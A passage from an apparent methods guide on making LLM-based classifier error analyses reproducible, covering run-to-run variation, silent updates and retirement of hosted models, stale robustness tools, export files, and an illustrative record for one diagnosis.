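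*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) compares individual labels across repeated runs. Runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking agreed with one another at a kappa of only about 0.77 to 0.80, at temperatures from 0 to 1. This model reasons at length before it answers, which gives small differences between runs more chances to grow. The service may also have varied in other ways.

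People who run a model themselves can prevent most of this. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens when they used 32-bit numbers, which take roughly twice the memory and computing time of 16-bit ones. Thinking Machines Lab has published software whose results do not depend on the batch, and got identical results each time it used the software to run an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

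However, a quick check of repeatability can be misleading. One of the Qwen models that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested gave exactly the same results at every batch size they tried when the texts had 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens, more than half of the positions showed small numerical differences in batches of 8 or 16. An analyst should therefore run this check on messages of realistic length. Users of a hosted model usually can't change the software, but they can send every message several times and report how many labels changed.

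### Hosted models that change under the same name

A company with its own copy of a model can keep the weights file. If it uses a hosted model, it has to refer to the model by name. Some names are aliases, which point to whatever version the provider currently recommends. Others identify a snapshot, which is a single fixed version, and often include a date.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. DeepSeek kept the alias `deepseek-chat` for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing a seed does not protect against these changes. Five of the nine providers documented names that customers can use to pin a snapshot, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the provider's published evaluations.

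The same weights can behave differently on different services. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format, while Groq does not disclose the format it uses. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not. A record therefore needs to include the host's name as well as the model's.

Unannounced changes to hosted models are hard to count from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 of these models every hour for more than four months. They sent each model the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when a model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive windows of 24 requests and counted only unusually large shifts.

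Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none affected the 19 OpenAI models in the sample. The method can't distinguish new weights from new server software, and no provider confirmed a particular change. Nebius, one of the companies the researchers contacted, replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details.

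The customer-message company can watch for changes that affect its own work by rerunning the model on the same 200 messages. If two runs on the same day disagree on the label of one message, and a run the next month differs from both on 15, ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the change. The company should then repeat its error analysis before relying on the old figures.

### Models that providers withdraw

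Pinning a snapshot helps only while the provider still offers it. OpenAI warns customers that it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. In a *Deprecation notice* for 2026, the company listed dated snapshots for shutdown on 23 July, including `gpt-4o-search-preview-2025-03-11`.

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, estimated how much NLP research is affected when companies retire models. They used a language model to extract model names from 74,029 papers published since 2018, then compared them with the official retirement dates for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. In a manual check of 425 extracted names, 94.6% were correct.

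| Papers that use closed models from these companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one version the provider has deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one version the provider has shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Only versions the providers have shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The figures are as of June 2026. "Deprecated" means the provider has announced the model's retirement, so some deprecated models still worked. Many papers gave only a family name such as "GPT-4", which Dong and colleagues matched to the family's retirement date. Names too vague to match, such as "ChatGPT", did not count as retired, so the true shares may be higher.

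Providers can withdraw hosted models within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used eight hosted models to extract rules and conditions from written prompts between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn four of them, so nobody can repeat the full experiment. But Sarkar had stored 293 raw outputs and could still rerun several of the analyses and correct mistakes in those analyses.

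The stored outputs also showed how much unrecorded choices could affect the results. Some prompts had been run on the same model in more than one round of testing, and two reasonable rules for choosing between the rounds gave different results for four of the eight models. The share of cases in which a model extracted the same items every time was 28% under one rule and 20.5% under the other.

Another error probably came from a time limit in Sarkar's own program, which treated any answer that took longer than 60 seconds as a failed connection. An early version of the study concluded that two companies' models were inaccessible, but Sarkar withdrew that claim. An analyst who drops unanswered messages without recording the time limit could make a similar mistake, because difficult messages may get slow answers more often.

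When a hosted model disappears, the colleague at the company can still rerun the original analysis on the model's stored outputs and try a new model on the stored messages. The colleague can no longer pursue the second aim, testing the old model on new complaints, unless another company still hosts it. In that case, the colleague must first check that the other service's labels match the stored predictions for the same messages.

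### Robustness tools without recent updates

Analysis software also stops working, although usually more slowly. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 tools on GitHub. They called a tool active if its main code had changed during the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active and 22 were inactive. The owners of the remaining tool, PromptBench, had archived it, making its repository read-only.

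| Tool for testing language models | Year of last change |
|---|---|
| Robustness Gym | 2021 |
| TextFlint | 2022 |
| OpenAttack | 2022 |
| TextAttack | 2025 |

All four count as inactive, including TextAttack, whose last change came more than 180 days before the cut-off. Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was still being updated. CleverHans, a library for attacking models, had more than 6,400 GitHub stars but no recent changes.

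Owotogbe and colleagues estimate a median of 40.63 months from a tool's first change to inactivity, using a method that accounts for the five projects still active. They estimate that a tool has about a 30% chance of staying active for five years. One paragraph of the paper gives the median as 34.7 months. The difference is almost exactly 180 days, probably because the higher figure includes the waiting period after a tool's last change and the lower one doesn't.

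An inactive tool may still be usable. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that a finished tool may need few changes and still give stable results. But the tool can stop working when other software changes. For example, it may call a function that a newer version of a library no longer contains, or it may not accept the output format of newer models.

The 28 tools do not include Errudite, CheckList, LIT or Azimuth, so these figures do not describe their condition. Errudite's installation instructions show how many things an old analysis can depend on. As of September 2025, Wu and colleagues specified Python 3.6, released in 2016, and version 0.9.0 of AllenNLP, the library that runs BiDAF. Users also had to download preprocessed data and a trained model. The repository had no numbered releases, so the name "Errudite" alone does not identify which code an analysis used.

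A better record includes the exact version of the code and of every library. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend recording the date, the settings, known limitations and whether anyone was maintaining the tool at the time. The analyst can save the whole software environment in a container, which packages a program with its libraries. This avoids many installation problems but can't restore a hosted model or a missing download.

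### Files that outlast the software

A colleague can rerun most analyses without the original tool if the analyst exports a few simple files. The most useful is a table with one row per message, containing the text, the reference label and the model's complete answer. Almost any program can read such a table. Storing the complete answer matters because the program that extracts a label from it may contain a mistake.

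Every message needs a permanent identifier. Row numbers are unreliable because "message 512" becomes a different message when someone sorts the file or removes a duplicate. With permanent identifiers, an analyst can store a slice as a list of identifiers, which is essential for slices selected by hand or by a language model.

The analyst should record the query in plain text and define every term. Another programmer can easily rewrite Errudite's `length(q) > 20` in a different language if the record explains what counts as a token. A condition such as `ENT(g) == PERSON` is harder to reproduce because it depends on a tagger. If the analyst stores the tagger's output as an extra column, the programmer can select the same questions without running the tagger again.

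Test suites can outlast their software in the same way. The negation template described earlier produces 60 sentences, and each one fits on a single line:

`{"id": "neg-017", "text": "I can't say I love the packaging", "expected": "negative"}`

The analyst should also keep the template so that others can extend it. For invariance and directional tests, each line needs the original text, the edited text and the expected relation between the two predictions. For results from a language model, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends storing the prompts, model settings and outputs, and considering a local open-weight model if reproducibility is especially important.

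### How often researchers publish the details

Few published evaluations come with enough information for a rerun. The earlier figure, that 6.0% of Hugging Face models had evaluation results, dates from 2020. More recently, Dong and colleagues found that 14.0% of 56,359 mentions of closed models in NLP papers gave an exact snapshot. Even for open-weight models, 19% of mentions left out the model's size, although families such as Llama and Qwen come in many sizes.

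The two counts can't show whether documentation has improved since 2020, because the first is about results on model pages and the second about model names in papers. A paper can also identify its model exactly but omit the prompt or the queries.

Dong and colleagues propose that papers using hosted models report four additional items: how the authors accessed the model, whether the provider had scheduled its retirement, how others could check the results afterwards, and how much the experiment cost. For the third, authors could release the raw outputs, report results for an open-weight substitute, or state that exact repetition will be impossible.

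### A complete record for one diagnosis

The record below covers the diagnosis about "thanks". In this example, the company's classifier is a hosted language model with a prompt. The file names, dates and settings are invented, like the figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier misreads complaints that contain thanks more often than other complaints |
| Suspected cause | The word itself pushes the prediction towards "positive" |
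| Messages | `messages_v3.csv`, with 1,000 messages from January to June 2026, permanent identifiers and a file hash |
| Reference labels | Codebook version 2; two annotators, and a third for disagreements |
| Exclusions | 14 duplicates and 3 empty messages before labelling; no removals from the slice |
| Model | Snapshot of 12 March 2026, through the provider's own service |
| Availability | In service on 2 November 2026; shutdown due on 30 April 2027, according to the provider's page that day |
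| Prompt and settings | `prompt_v5.txt`; temperature 0; no seed; one message per request; no search or other tools |
| Failed requests | Limit of 60 seconds and three attempts; an answer for every message |
| Repeated runs | Three on 2 November; different labels for 6 of 1,000 messages, one of them in the slice; all figures from the first run |
| Query | Reference label "negative", and "thanks", "thank you" or "thx" as whole words in upper or lower case; no tagger |
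| Other queries | Five more on the same messages, all in `queries.txt` |
| Result | 30 errors in 40 complaints (75%), against 30 in the other 60 (50%); a gap of 25 points, with a margin of 18 |
| Edit test | 12 of 30 errors corrected after deleting the word, 9 of 30 after deleting an unimportant word; both versions in `edits.csv` |
| Conclusion | A possible weakness on the slice; no good evidence that the word causes it |
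| Prediction | A higher error rate for complaints with thanks, in a new sample of at least 55 complaints of each kind |
| Software | `analysis.py`, with its version and a list of library versions |
| After the shutdown | Complete answers in `predictions.csv`; an open-weight model's answers to the same messages |
| Usage | 3,060 requests, with the number of tokens and the cost in `usage.csv` |

A file hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If anyone changes a single character, the code will almost certainly change too, so the colleague can compare codes to confirm that both analyses used the same messages.

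The number of other queries on record affects how much weight the result deserves. For a single query chosen in advance, a gap of 25 points would be fairly convincing, with a p-value of about 0.01. After six queries, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.008, so the analyst should treat the weakness as provisional.

The colleague can test the prediction until the provider shuts the model down. With 55 new complaints of each kind, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 25 points. The colleague should label these complaints without seeing the classifier's answers, and they should add the result to the record even if it contradicts the original claim.
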